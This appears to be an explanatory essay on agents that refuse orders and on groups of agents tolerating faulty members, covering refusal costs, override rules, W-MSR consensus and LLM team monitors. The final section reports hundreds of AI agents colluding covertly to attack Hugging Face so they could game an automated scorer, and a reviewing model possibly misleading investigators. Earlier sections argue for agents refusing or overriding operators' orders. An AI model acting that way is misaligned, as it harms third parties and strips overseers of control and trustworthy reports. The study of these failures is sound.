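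Suppose 200 driverless cars, identical except for their memories, have orders to stay on the highway at 100 km/h until the hospital exit. One stretch is lined with cones, though the speed limit there is still 100. Forty of the cars have a stored memory of a collision near cones, and all forty disobey their orders by leaving at an earlier exit. A monitor that recorded the whole road and every order, but not the cars' memories, could not distinguish these forty from the other 160 beforehand. Its best prediction would be that every car will comply, which is right for 80% of the cars but misses every refusal.

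The monitor could predict the cars' behavior better without new cameras. If it had a copy of each car's stored cases, current mood and rebellion threshold, it could calculate that car's response in advance, because nothing in the 2015 design depends on chance. It could also track individual cars over time, since a car that has left the highway before reaching the cones on three occasions will probably do so again, even if nobody knows why.

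The reverse inference, from behavior to perception or memory, is much weaker. If two cars with the same orders behave differently on the same road, they may have perceived or remembered different things, but one may also have a lower threshold or a broken sensor. In the drone simulation, the difference could be due to chance. To find the cause, the authority would need a log of each car's focus, retrieved memory and mood at the time.

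## When an agent should refuse an order

Researchers who want agents to be able to refuse orders usually give the example of a guide dog, which stays at the kerb if its owner tells it to go while a car is coming. But an agent can also refuse an order that has nothing wrong with it, as when a car leaves the highway because it associates traffic cones with a collision. Whether a machine should have this ability depends on how good its judgment is, how much harm its mistakes could do, and whether somebody can overrule it.

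### Four claims behind the argument

Aha and Coman argue that refusing an order can serve ethics, safety and the solidarity of a team. Briggs and Scheutz (2015) drew up tests that a robot should apply before it accepts an order. Mirsky and Stone, whose model *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* describes, set out five steps that an agent such as a robot guide dog should go through before it overrides one. Their approaches differ, but the case for refusal needs four claims:

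1. People give orders on the basis of incomplete information.
2. The agent sometimes knows something that the person doesn't.
3. The agent can judge well enough when this matters.
4. Wrongly refusing an order costs less than wrongly obeying one.

*R-HTN* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) cites experiments from 2014 in which people controlled several uncrewed aircraft at once. The operators often failed to reroute an aircraft when it flew over airspace that had unexpectedly become restricted, partly because they were busy with other tasks. Better displays or fewer aircraft per person would reduce these lapses without requiring aircraft to disobey. But neither would help with an order that was right when the person gave it and is wrong a second later, as when a passenger tells a car to overtake just before the lorry ahead swerves.

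A robot sometimes knows more than the person it is working with. Boggs and colleagues describe a robot helping a person carry a large package through a warehouse. The person is walking backwards, so when the robot sees an obstacle behind them, it stops and warns them. In other cases, the person knows more. In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a robot refused to walk off a ledge until the person promised to catch it. It also refused to walk into an obstacle until the person explained that the obstacle wasn't solid.

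Both refusals were reasonable given what the robot knew, and both brought out the missing fact. That is a fair reply to the objection if somebody is there to answer, has time and tells the truth. The agent also has to work out whether the person is missing something. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026), which models the problem as a game between a human leader and an agent follower, notes that the agent needs a model of what the human intends and knows. Without one, it can't distinguish a person who hasn't noticed the obstacle from one who knows it is made of cardboard.

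The claim about judgment is the weakest of the four. Briggs and Scheutz's robot checks five things about an order: whether it knows how to carry the order out, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do so now given its other goals, whether its role obliges it to, and whether doing so would break a norm. Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues point out in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents* that none of these checks covers risk or expense. The robot therefore couldn't refuse an order for being much riskier or more expensive than the person had assumed.

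Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, ask what an agent has to know when no option satisfies all its constraints. In one of their simulations, an autonomous ship has an urgent order to return to base when it learns that a sailor has fallen overboard. It has only enough fuel for a limited search. A policy that weighs the value of a rescue against the value of returning sometimes turns the ship around after it has spotted the sailor. Most people would find that appalling, because they treat rescue as a duty once they have seen the person. A policy that never abandons a sailor it has spotted did almost as well on both measures over 1,000 simulated voyages. The agent therefore has to know that sighting the sailor changes its duty, which a fixed value for "rescue" doesn't capture.

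Jones and colleagues use scenarios like this one to derive seven kinds of knowledge that such an agent needs, including how reliable its information is and what type of conflict it faces. None of the ten existing approaches they compare covers all seven. They judge that Briggs and Scheutz's tests cover four in part and none in full. Jones and colleagues based the list on their own analysis of invented scenarios, not on studies of how people decide, so another team might draw up a different one. The list still shows how much an agent would need to know to handle conflicts that nobody foresaw.

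Supporters of refusal can reply that many refusals don't require this much knowledge. A guide dog only has to notice an approaching car, and Jones and colleagues accept that existing methods will often be good enough in closed domains. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* also recommends matching the disobedience to the agent's level of autonomy. On that view, a car that can recognise obstacles but little else might refuse to drive into one, but shouldn't choose a new destination for its passenger. This reply narrows the claim, supporting refusal only where designers have tested the agent's judgment.

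### What a refusal costs

The claim about losses depends on the numbers. Suppose 2% of the orders that passengers give a driverless car are harmful, and obeying a harmful order causes an average loss of 100. The car recognises and refuses 90% of the harmful orders but also refuses 5% of the good ones.

| Average cost per order | Always obeys | Refuses, wrong refusal costs 5 | Refuses, wrong refusal costs 50 |
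|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful orders carried out | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Good orders refused | 0 | 0.245 | 2.45 |
| Total | 2.00 | 0.445 | 2.65 |

If a wrong refusal does 5 units of harm, perhaps because the passenger arrives a few minutes late, the car that always obeys does more than four times as much harm on average as the car that can refuse. If a wrong refusal does 50 units of harm, perhaps because the passenger misses an operation, the obedient car is better. The two cars are equal when a wrong refusal does 1.8/0.049, or about 37, units of harm. Because good orders are far more common than harmful ones, the obedient car can be better even when a wrong refusal does much less harm than wrong obedience.

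If the penalty for a wrong refusal is 50, making the car catch every harmful order would only reduce the total penalty from 2.65 to 2.45, which is still worse than always obeying. Cutting its wrong refusals from 5% of good orders to 1% would reduce the total to 0.69.

A better-designed car would also consider the stakes of each order. Suppose obeying a harmful order does 100 units of harm and refusing a harmless one does c units. If p is the probability that the order is harmful, refusing does less expected harm when p × 100 is greater than (1 − p) × c. The car should then refuse when p is above about 5% if c is 5, but only above about 33% if c is 50. The car has the same error rates as the earlier speeding monitor, so only about 27% of the orders it flags are harmful. A warning therefore justifies refusing to change lanes, where c is 5, but not refusing to drive to the hospital, where c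 is 50.

These averages don't account for who is harmed. A wrong refusal mostly harms the passenger, while wrong obedience may harm a pedestrian. A passenger choosing between two cars might therefore prefer the obedient one even when it does more harm overall. The averages also treat each refusal separately, but a passenger who has seen that nearly three in four refusals are mistaken will probably stop taking them seriously.

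### Checking each move against built-in directives

R-HTN gives an agent a simpler basis for refusal than a calculation of costs. It builds on hierarchical task network planning, in which a program breaks a task into simpler tasks until it reaches single actions. The agent alternates between planning and acting, so it can respond when the world changes. Its designers give it directives, such as "avoid any red zone". Each directive is a test that returns true if a situation violates it.

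Before every action, the agent does the following:

1. It tests the current situation. If a directive is already broken, this is a present discrepancy, and the agent changes its list of tasks.
2. If there is no present discrepancy, it works out what situation the next action would produce and tests that. If the action would break a directive, this is a projected discrepancy, and the agent again changes its list.
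3. If both tests are clear, it carries out the action, observes the result and continues planning.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare two versions of an agent that respond differently to a discrepancy. One stops and waits for a new order. The other repairs its plan and still tries to reach the goal.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is at column 6, row 4 of a grid whose rows are numbered from the top. Its operator has ordered it to column 3, row 8, and its next planned move is down. A red zone covers columns 6 and 7 in rows 5 and 6, so moving down would take the aircraft into it. The stopping version halts here, while the repairing version counts how many steps to the destination would remain after each of the other moves.

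| Move | New position | Steps left | In the red zone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | column 6, row 5 | 6 | yes |
| Left | column 5, row 4 | 6 | no |
| Right | column 7, row 4 | 8 | no |
| Up | column 6, row 3 | 8 | no |

The aircraft moves left and replans from there. It can now fly down past the zone, and the detour doesn't lengthen the route, because the aircraft had to go left at some point anyway.

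If the destination were directly behind the zone, at column 6, row 8, moving left, right or up would each leave the aircraft five steps away, and the published rule has no tie-breaker. An aircraft that moved up would return to its original cell on the next move and could repeat this until it ran out of energy. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report that some aircraft run out of energy while navigating around red zones, but they don't attribute this to ties.

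The aircraft test used five aircraft, each with a destination, on a grid of 20 by 20 cells with ten red zones. The zones stayed fixed in some runs and jumped to new places in others. The third type of agent in the comparison ignored the directives and followed orders. Each result is the average of 100 runs at a given rate of zone movement.

| Per run of five aircraft | Follows orders | Stops | Repairs its plan |
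|---|---|---|---|
| Destinations reached | 2 to 3 | 2 to 2.5 | 4 to 4.5 |
| Directive violations | 4 to 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy used | 140 to 160 | least | a little over half the obedient agents' use |

The scoring accounts for much of this result. Each aircraft started with 38 points of energy. An ordinary move used 1 point, but every move into, out of or within a red zone used 20. An obedient aircraft that entered a zone therefore had at most 18 points left, and its next move would use them up unless the zone had jumped away. Entering a zone almost always ended the flight, so aircraft that avoided zones were bound to do better. With a penalty of 3 instead of 20, the obedient aircraft would probably have reached most of their destinations.

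Whether these aircraft rebelled is also questionable. The operator wanted them to save energy and stay out of red zones, so the repaired plans departed from the expected route but served the operator's purpose. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary safety constraint could do the same job. They suggest that an aircraft would truly rebel if it concluded that it had to enter a red zone to avoid a crash.

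The second test comes closer to refusal. A player sends a game character to collect gold from a map with monsters on it, and a directive makes the character a coward that never enters a monster's cell. It walks around any monster in its way, but if one is standing on the gold, the character abandons the order. Obedient characters died in more than half of the games, while cowardly ones never died. The cowardly characters that repaired their plans also collected the most gold. Cowardice was a good strategy in this game because a fight had even odds and usually left the winner close to death.

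Stopping did badly in both tests because nobody helped the agent after it stopped. Stopping might have done much better with an attentive operator, and it at least leaves the decision to a person.

The method has several other limits. Programmers have to write the repair procedures by hand for each domain, so an agent with a new directive may detect a violation but have no procedure for repairing it. The agent looks only one move ahead, which is enough on an open grid but not where it could enter a dead end that it can't back out of. It also assumes that every action has a single predictable result, but wind could blow a real aircraft sideways into a zone. If an action would break two directives at once, the agent picks one arbitrarily and repairs the plan for that one. Neither test included such a conflict, although an agent most needs good judgment about refusing when rules conflict.

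### Refusing for a good cause and breaking a promise

An agent can also depart from an order because it has found something better to do, which may harm the person relying on it. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) studies this problem with a simulated rescue vehicle. Its user orders it to rescue John, who will die if the vehicle doesn't reach him before a deadline. On the way, it could turn aside to help Sheila, and some routes cross hazard zones that it has a norm to avoid.

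They compare five kinds of agent. An "amoral" agent drives straight to John through the hazards. A utilitarian agent detours to Sheila, also through hazards, and John dies. A deontic agent, which follows norms but doesn't look for extra people to rescue, takes a safe route to John. An agent that combines the utilitarian and deontic rules takes a safe route to Sheila, but John still dies. The "dutiful" agent also checks whether a detour would make the original rescue impossible, so it passes Sheila by, rescues John, and then has time to pick up a third person, Max.

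The utilitarian agent makes this mistake because it doesn't look far enough ahead. It gains 100 points for each person rescued and 50 for each person on board, and loses 100 for each death, with smaller deductions for time and hazards. It accepts a detour if its score just after the extra pickup would be higher than its current score. Suppose the agent loses 8 points for the time it takes to reach Sheila. Picking her up then improves the score by 50 − 8 = 42, so the agent goes. If John's deadline passes a minute after the pickup, the agent has not counted the 100 points it loses for his death. Looking further ahead might correct this without a separate rule about promises.

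In the experiments, the dutiful agent completed its assigned rescues at a high rate and still made extra ones, while the agent that combined utility and norms behaved very differently. Checking commitments seems useful even for an agent that looks far ahead, because others plan around a promise. If another vehicle has passed John by because the agent was on its way to him, a detour does more harm than the agent can see.

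### How firmly a drone should insist

Boggs and colleagues used their herbicide drones, which object to harming endangered plants, to find out how often an agent should persist after its operator rejects an objection. They put five drones and one operator on a 10-by-10 grid and varied how often the operator rejected an objection, how often a drone then gave in, the number of plants, and the share that were endangered. They ran each combination three times. The paper's value for a drone's "rebelliousness" is its probability of giving in, so a higher value means a more obedient drone.

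When drones persisted more often, they saved more endangered plants and removed fewer invasive ones. The percentages saved and removed each differed by about 20 points between drones that always persisted and drones that always gave in, and by about 60 points between an operator who never rejected objections and one who always did.

Boggs and colleagues say this difference arises because a drone's persistence matters only if the operator has rejected its objection. That can't be the whole explanation, because the operator's firmness likewise matters only if the drone would give in. A drone sprays a disputed target when the operator insists and the drone yields. If the operator insists with probability r and the drone yields with probability g, the drone sprays with probability r × g, so the two have equal influence. The difference must come from something else, perhaps from how the program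 records disputes and assigns new targets afterwards.

Persistence raised the score in missions where saving endangered plants counted twice as much as removing invasive ones, lowered it where the weights were reversed, and made no difference where they were equal. This is because the two effects were equal and opposite. With a weighted average, gaining 20 points on the more important measure and losing 20 on the other improves the score by (2 × 20 − 20)/3, or about 7 points. By the same arithmetic, the best drone either always persists or always gives in, depending on the weights, so the experiment gives little support to the idea of an ideal rate in between. A drone could do better by persisting over only some targets, for example by giving in when spraying would kill one endangered plant and five invasive ones.

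*Rebel Agents That Adapt to Goal Expectation Failures* (Mohammad, Cox and Molineaux, 2020) describes an agent that decides what to refuse by reasoning rather than at random. The agent expects achieved goals to stay achieved. If it finds that one of its own actions has undone a goal, it checks whether pursuing its remaining goals would do similar damage and refuses those that would. In the paper's example, the agent has to remove two invasive plants and preserve three native ones. It sprays the first invasive plant and accidentally kills a native plant beside it. It then refuses to spray the second because it predicts that doing so would kill the other two native plants. It achieves three of its five goals, while an agent that always obeys achieves two.

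The rebel agent achieved more goals than an obedient one in tests on 2,000 random layouts with 1 to 20 goals each. But counting goals favors the rebel agent, because each refusal usually gives up one invasive plant and saves at least one native plant, so it seldom lowers the total. The agent also refuses orders only after it has done some damage, which would be a poor way to discover that an order harms people.

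Mohammad and colleagues propose that when an agent's expectation fails, it should check whether its own model of the action was wrong. An agent that thought herbicide affected only the target could then learn that herbicide also kills the neighbouring plants, and might find another way to remove the target instead of refusing. The experiment didn't include this learning, so its benefit is plausible but not yet shown.

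### Obeying, cheating quietly or protesting openly

An agent that objects to a norm can obey it, break it and hope nobody notices, or break it openly in protest. In their paper on disobedience, Slavkovik and colleagues show how an agent could choose among these options, using the example of activists who post breast-health images on a platform that bans them. The method compares the options in pairs. It gives each reason a justifying weight, which measures how strongly the reason supports an option, and a requiring weight, which measures how strongly it counts against choosing the alternative.

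A reason can make an act permissible without making it compulsory. For example, a passenger's wish to see the coast may justify taking the longer road, but it doesn't make taking the shorter road wrong.

Three reasons favour protesting over obeying: public health, the chance of changing the rule, and the integrity of taking an open stand. Two reasons favour obeying, which are keeping the account and preserving people's general respect for the rules.

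| Comparison | Support for protest | Case against the alternative | Support for the alternative | Case against protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protest or obey | 8 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Protest or break the rule covertly | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Protest is acceptable if the support for it is at least as large as the case against it, which is true in both comparisons (8 to 3 and 6 to 4). Protest is required if the case against the alternative is larger than the support for that alternative, which is also true in both (5 to 4 and 4 to 3). The agent therefore protests openly.

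Both requirements hold by a single point, using numbers that Slavkovik and colleagues chose to illustrate the method. If longer account bans added one point of support to each alternative, the scores would be 5 against 5 and 4 against 4, so the agent would be allowed to protest but no longer required to. Obeying and posting covertly would also be acceptable. A harsher sanction might therefore turn open protesters into covert violators, and the platform would lose the information it got from their protests. The method has a third weight for ranking acceptable options, but the example doesn't need it and gives it no values. Designers who use the method still have to decide how to choose all of these numbers.

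Singh and Singh, whose work the same paper discusses, make the stronger claim that an agent has a duty to violate a norm when following it would damage the value the norm is meant to serve. Suppose a lorry with failed brakes is closing in on a car travelling at 100 km/h, the lane beside the car is full, and the road ahead is clear. The speed limit exists for safety, but keeping to it would cause a collision, so on this view the car must exceed it.

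An agent has no duty to break a norm merely because obeying it serves little purpose in a particular case. A speed limit does little for safety on an empty road at three in the morning, but obeying it doesn't make anyone less safe, so a driver in a hurry has no duty to break it. The agent also has to know what the norm is for, and many norms serve more than one purpose. A speed limit may protect the neighbours' sleep as well as drivers' lives. It also works partly because other drivers can rely on it, which they can't do if every car decides for itself when the limit has stopped serving its purpose. It would be safer to confine the duty to cases where the harm from obeying is serious, immediate and clear.

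If there is such a duty, an authority should also be concerned about agents that obeyed when they shouldn't have. Slavkovik and colleagues' process for classifying violations can't find these agents. If the car keeps to 100 and the lorry hits it, the process finds no violation, labels the car "obedient" and closes the case.

### Notice, reasons and a way to be overruled

An agent that can refuse is harder to predict. Dannenhauer and colleagues add that operators who know an agent can change its goals may suspect a refusal whenever it does something unexpected. They illustrate this with a drone that must deliver a package and return. If it detours around a fire that the operator can't see, the operator might reasonably think it has gone to collect a second package. Operators who have to ask about every such detour may stop using the drone.

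The drone should therefore tell its operator when it departs from what the operator expects, preferably beforehand. This can be difficult because the drone may not know what the operator expects. In one version of the example, the drone avoids flying over water because it considers this dangerous, but the operator doesn't know this. The drone flies around a lake without realising that this will surprise the operator. Comparing plans before take-off would reveal the difference. Too many messages during the flight, however, might lead the operator to question every small deviation.

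Which reason is useful to the operator depends on where the disagreement came from. The operator needs to hear about the preference in the lake case and the observation in the fire case. In a third case, the drone abandons its delivery to airlift a car crash victim to hospital, and the operator needs to know that it has adopted a new goal. The operator may also ask why the drone didn't deliver the package afterwards. Carrying the victim used too much fuel, and to explain this the drone has to keep a record of the plans it rejected as well as the one it followed. An agent that has taken thousands of actions can't store every alternative it considered, but working out the answer only when somebody asks may take too long.

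Dannenhauer and colleagues recommend that an agent that rejects a goal should show, as far as possible, that it found no acceptable plan for achieving the goal. The agent usually can't prove that no such plan exists, but it can let the operator suggest other plans, then explain what is wrong with each one. This may also lead to a plan that both accept.

The operator may still disagree after hearing the reasons. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues endorse a requirement from *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that the user be able to override a disobedient agent, though R-HTN doesn't yet allow this. The herbicide drones, by contrast, keep the final say. In their paper on refusals, Slavkovik and colleagues make the right to overrule a machine depend on its reason for refusing.

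| Why the machine refuses | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | no |
| Danger to the user | yes |
| Danger to other people or the surroundings | no |
| Danger to the machine | in an emergency |
| The act is unethical, antisocial or illegal | yes |
| The machine has more important work, or another machine should do it | in an emergency |

Most of the table follows the principle that people may accept a risk for themselves but not for others. Anyone who overrules the machine must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the order would break a norm, they must also understand this. A passenger could therefore make a taxi take an illegal U-turn on an empty street and pay the fine, but couldn't make it drive at a pedestrian.

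The guide dog doesn't fit the table well. According to the table, the owner may overrule a refusal that protects only the owner, but elsewhere in the paper Slavkovik and colleagues say the user should have no choice in this case, because obeying would lead directly to serious harm. The difference matters because an owner who can't see an approaching car can't judge the risk. Requiring users to understand the danger before they overrule a refusal, as the paper already does for norms, would resolve the inconsistency.

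Letting a supervisor override refusals also changes the loss they cause. Suppose that, for the earlier car, each refusal prompts a question to the supervisor, and the delay adds a loss of 1. The supervisor corrects 90% of the wrong refusals but also overrules 20% of the right ones. If a wrong refusal causes a loss of 50, the override reduces the average loss per order from 2.65 to 0.87, making the car much better than an obedient one. If a wrong refusal causes a loss of only 5, the average rises from 0.445 to 0.65, because the supervisor's mistakes now add more loss than the corrections prevent. The override is most useful when wrong refusals cause large losses and the supervisor is well informed.

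An agent doesn't always have time to discuss an order before refusing it. A car that has to brake for a pedestrian within a second can't wait for its passenger's opinion, so its designers have to decide in advance which orders it will refuse without discussion.

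## Keeping a group working when some members cannot be relied on

Somebody has to identify an agent before an authority can fine or exclude it. The assistants that adjusted limits in the file-sharing network didn't need to know which agents were breaking those limits, but the assistants themselves had to work properly. If any member of a group may be faulty, the group needs a decision procedure that limits the damage no matter which members are at fault.

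Designers of such methods usually assume the Byzantine fault model, in which a faulty agent may do anything, including telling different partners different things and colluding with other faulty agents. The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who have to agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. Intent doesn't matter in this model, so a damaged radio that garbles every message differently is as Byzantine as a saboteur. A method that tolerates the worst behaviour also tolerates anything milder, so the group never has to find out why an agent is misbehaving.

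### Discarding extreme values before averaging

Suppose five linked cars on the highway have to agree on the gap between them without a central controller. Each car starts with its own preferred gap, and the cars exchange and average their values until they agree, like the temperature sensors earlier. Researchers call this agreement consensus. One faulty car can ruin it by repeating the same number forever, because the other cars gradually move to that number, whatever it is.

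LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a simple defence called W-MSR (Weighted-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced). The designer first chooses F, the largest number of faulty neighbours that an agent should be able to tolerate. At every step, each agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' values and sorts them.
2. It discards the F largest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the F smallest values below its own.
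3. It averages the remaining values with its own and moves to the result.

Suppose a car has a gap of 10 metres and its neighbours report 9, 11, 12 and 100. The plain mean is 28.4. With F = 1, the car discards 100 and 9, and the mean of 10, 11 and 12 is 11. The car hasn't worked out which neighbour is faulty, and at least one of the discarded values is honest, because at most one of the two could be faulty.

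A more careful saboteur could report 11.5 instead of 100. The car would then discard 12 and keep 11.5, but this would do little harm. If a faulty value above the car's own survives, the car must have discarded F values at least as large. Those can't all be faulty, so a reliable neighbour has reported a value at least as high. The same reasoning applies to low values, so a reliable car never moves outside the range of the reliable cars' values.

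This guarantee depends on choosing F correctly, as the table shows for a car that starts at 10.

| Neighbours' values | F | Values kept | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 11, 12, 100 | 1 | 10, 11, 12 | 11 |
| 9, 11, 100, 100 | 1 | 10, 11, 100 | 40.3 |
| 9, 11, 100, 100 | 2 | 10, 11 | 10.5 |
| 9, 11, 12, 100 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

If F is too low, a second faulty neighbour can still influence the car, but if F is too high, the car ignores all its neighbours and never reaches agreement with them.

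Even with the right F, a faulty agent keeps some influence. LeBlanc and colleagues simulated 14 agents, one of them faulty. When the others used plain averaging, the faulty agent drove them outside the range of their starting values and prevented agreement. With W-MSR, they agreed on a value inside that range, but the faulty agent could still steer them to any value in the range by holding that value from the start. So if reliable cars might start with gaps anywhere from 5 to 40 metres, the designer has to make sure that a 5-metre gap is safe.

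### What the network needs

W-MSR also needs enough communication links in the right places. LeBlanc and colleagues show this with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to two agents in the other. One group starts at 10 and the other at 20, and F is 2. Each agent sees two values that differ from its own and discards both. No agent ever changes its value, so the groups never agree, even though no agent is faulty.

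This network would pass the usual test of reliability because at least five agents would have to be removed to disconnect it. That is enough for some older methods to reach agreement with two faulty members, but those methods need agents to know about routes beyond their own neighbours and tend to require a lot of computation. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) describes the stricter network condition as the trade-off for an algorithm that computers can run in practice.

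LeBlanc and colleagues call the stricter condition robustness. For F = 1, it requires that for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, either every member of one group has at least two neighbours outside that group, or at least two agents across both groups have at least two neighbours outside their own group. An agent with two such neighbours can't discard both their values if both are above or both are below its own, so its value starts to change. Two of these agents are needed because one may be faulty and refuse to change its value.

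In general, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least F + 1 agents across the two groups must each have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group, unless every member of one group has that many. LeBlanc and colleagues prove that W-MSR always succeeds if the network meets this condition and can fail if it doesn't, provided that at most F agents are faulty and each sends the same value to all its neighbours. If faulty agents can send different values to different neighbours, the links among the reliable agents alone must meet a similar condition. When everyone can communicate with everyone else, fewer than half the agents may be faulty if each faulty agent sends the same value to all its neighbours, and fewer than a third if it can send different ones. A convoy with one faulty car therefore needs at least three cars if the faulty car sends every other car the same value,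 and at least four if it can send them different values.

Checking an existing network is hard because the condition covers every pair of groups, and a network of only 20 agents has about 1.7 billion such pairs. Building a robust network from the start is easier. For F = 1, the designer can begin with three fully connected agents and have every newcomer receive values from at least three existing members. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) constructs networks that reach the highest possible robustness with the fewest links.

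Cars on a highway can't choose their links so freely, because their radios reach only nearby vehicles. They can relay values through other vehicles, and *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that relaying reduces the number of direct links W-MSR needs. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) instead has each agent keep giving some weight to its own starting value. This always limits the error and did better than W-MSR on a sparse network, but it doesn't produce exact agreement. Agents can also tolerate temporary link failures. When LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine steps out of ten, the 14 agents still agreed, but more slowly.

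### Which team structure copes best with a faulty member

Agents built on language models mostly exchange text, so they can't sort one another's messages like numbers and discard the highest. Their designers have to rely on choosing which agents communicate with each other and which agents check others' work.

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared six existing teams of two to five agents. They made one agent in each team faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They did not tell the other agents. The teams worked on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, and all scores ran from 0 to 100.

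| Structure | Who talks to whom | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | members confer below a superior | 5.5 |
| Flat | everyone confers with everyone | 10.5 |
| Linear | each agent passes work to the next | 23.7 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the superior agent, which sees several answers to the same question and can reject a bad one. In a linear team, no agent has alternative answers to compare.

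The ranking is less certain than the table suggests, because there were only two teams of each structure and they also differed in size and roles. One linear team and one flat team did only programming, the task that errors damaged most, which may have made those structures look worse. The paper's conclusion gives different figures for hierarchical teams, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors. These may be percentages of the original score instead of points, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

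The faulty agent in the hierarchical teams was also always a subordinate. In separate programming tests on one flat and one linear team, Huang and colleagues found that a faulty agent did more harm when it gave instructions than when it carried them out. The linear team scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty programmer. A hierarchy may therefore protect a team from faulty subordinates but make it more dependent on the agent in charge.

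As with W-MSR, obvious errors did less harm than moderate ones. Inserting more errors into a message sometimes improved the result, because another agent noticed them and asked for a correction. In one case, the correction also removed an existing mistake. False reassurances were harder to catch, and all six teams could accept broken code when a faulty agent added a comment claiming to have fixed a bug.

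Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, Challenger, is an added instruction for every agent to question the work it receives. The second, Inspector, is an extra agent that reads and corrects all messages. The table gives the share of programming problems that a three-agent linear team solved.

| | No remedy | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
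| Rewritten instructions | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Inserted errors | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

With rewritten instructions, the two remedies together recovered 31.7 of the 32.9 points lost, or 96%. When no agent was faulty, challenging caused a small loss of about three problems out of 164. But the inspector was always reliable in these tests, and a faulty one could alter all of the team's messages. The tests also used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, several generations behind the models of 2026, so current teams may respond differently.

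### Resetting the conversation

A team can also watch for signs of trouble and start again before it acts on a mistake. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested this in a detective game. One agent knows what the culprit looks like, another knows what ten suspects look like, and they exchange information until the first agent accuses a suspect. The accusation ends the game, so a hasty one can lose it for both agents.

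One monitor, used in a game where agents try to identify a suspect, measures how uncertain an agent is. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, so if an agent is about to name a suspect but its model spreads the probability over several names, the agent is probably confused. The monitor combines measures of this spread with the number of turns so far to estimate the chance of winning. If the estimate is too low, the program clears the conversation and restarts the game.

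One reset raised the share of games won by 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. With Qwen-2.5-72B, it rose from 59.8% to 70.1%. When the program reset only the confused agent's latest step and left the conversation in place, the share was 56.6%, lower than with no reset. False information in the shared conversation would explain this, because the agent would read it again and make the same mistake. Resetting the conversation would remove that information whoever wrote it, so the program doesn't need to identify the source.

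The timing of the reset also matters. With the least accurate monitor, the team won only 62.0% of games, so most of the gain came from restarting the right games rather than just having a second chance. Resets also made games take 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns. Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 alarms and found nothing visibly wrong in 24% of them. Almost half of the alarms involved false information that an agent had shared.

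They also tried the method in a simulation where agents share a fishery. The program couldn't put back fish the agents had already caught, so it could only make them repeat their latest discussion. With one model, the fishery survived in 11 of 20 games (55%) instead of 7 (35%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The word "rogue" in the title is a little misleading, because the monitor checks for signs of uncertainty. An agent that lies confidently, or shares a mistaken belief with everyone else, may show none.

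### When most members go wrong together

All of these methods work best when faulty members are few and fail independently. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a case in which neither condition held. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

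The agents were well coordinated. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, divided the work into projects, and recruited one another for tasks. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the rest.

The agents' apparent motive was to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help their peers.

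Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. The agents that found the messages were mostly already looking for a way to cheat, so they weren't a random sample, and this doesn't mean that nine in ten agents of this kind would attack a company. The 700 attackers were no more than a few per cent of all the agents launched, but about 58% of those in contact with one another. W-MSR can't protect a group in which more than half the members are faulty.

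The agents weren't independent either. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of one research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood one another's terse messages at once, perhaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks. They also shared the false belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their joint work was an attempt to defeat this check, which OpenAI wasn't running. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages without correcting the belief, because an agent that asked its peers was asking others who held it too.

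Shared errors can make a majority vote much less reliable. Suppose five agents vote on a question and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 0.9% of cases. Now suppose each agent is still wrong 10% of the time, but in 5% of cases all five make the same mistake, and their other errors are independent. The majority is then wrong in about 5.1% of cases. Adding more agents that share this mistake can't bring the rate below 5%.

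The same problem arises when choosing an inspector. METR's investigators had too many records to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them, so the figures above may contain errors. An inspector from a different developer would be better, though models trained on similar text may still share some mistakes.

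### When the outlier is right

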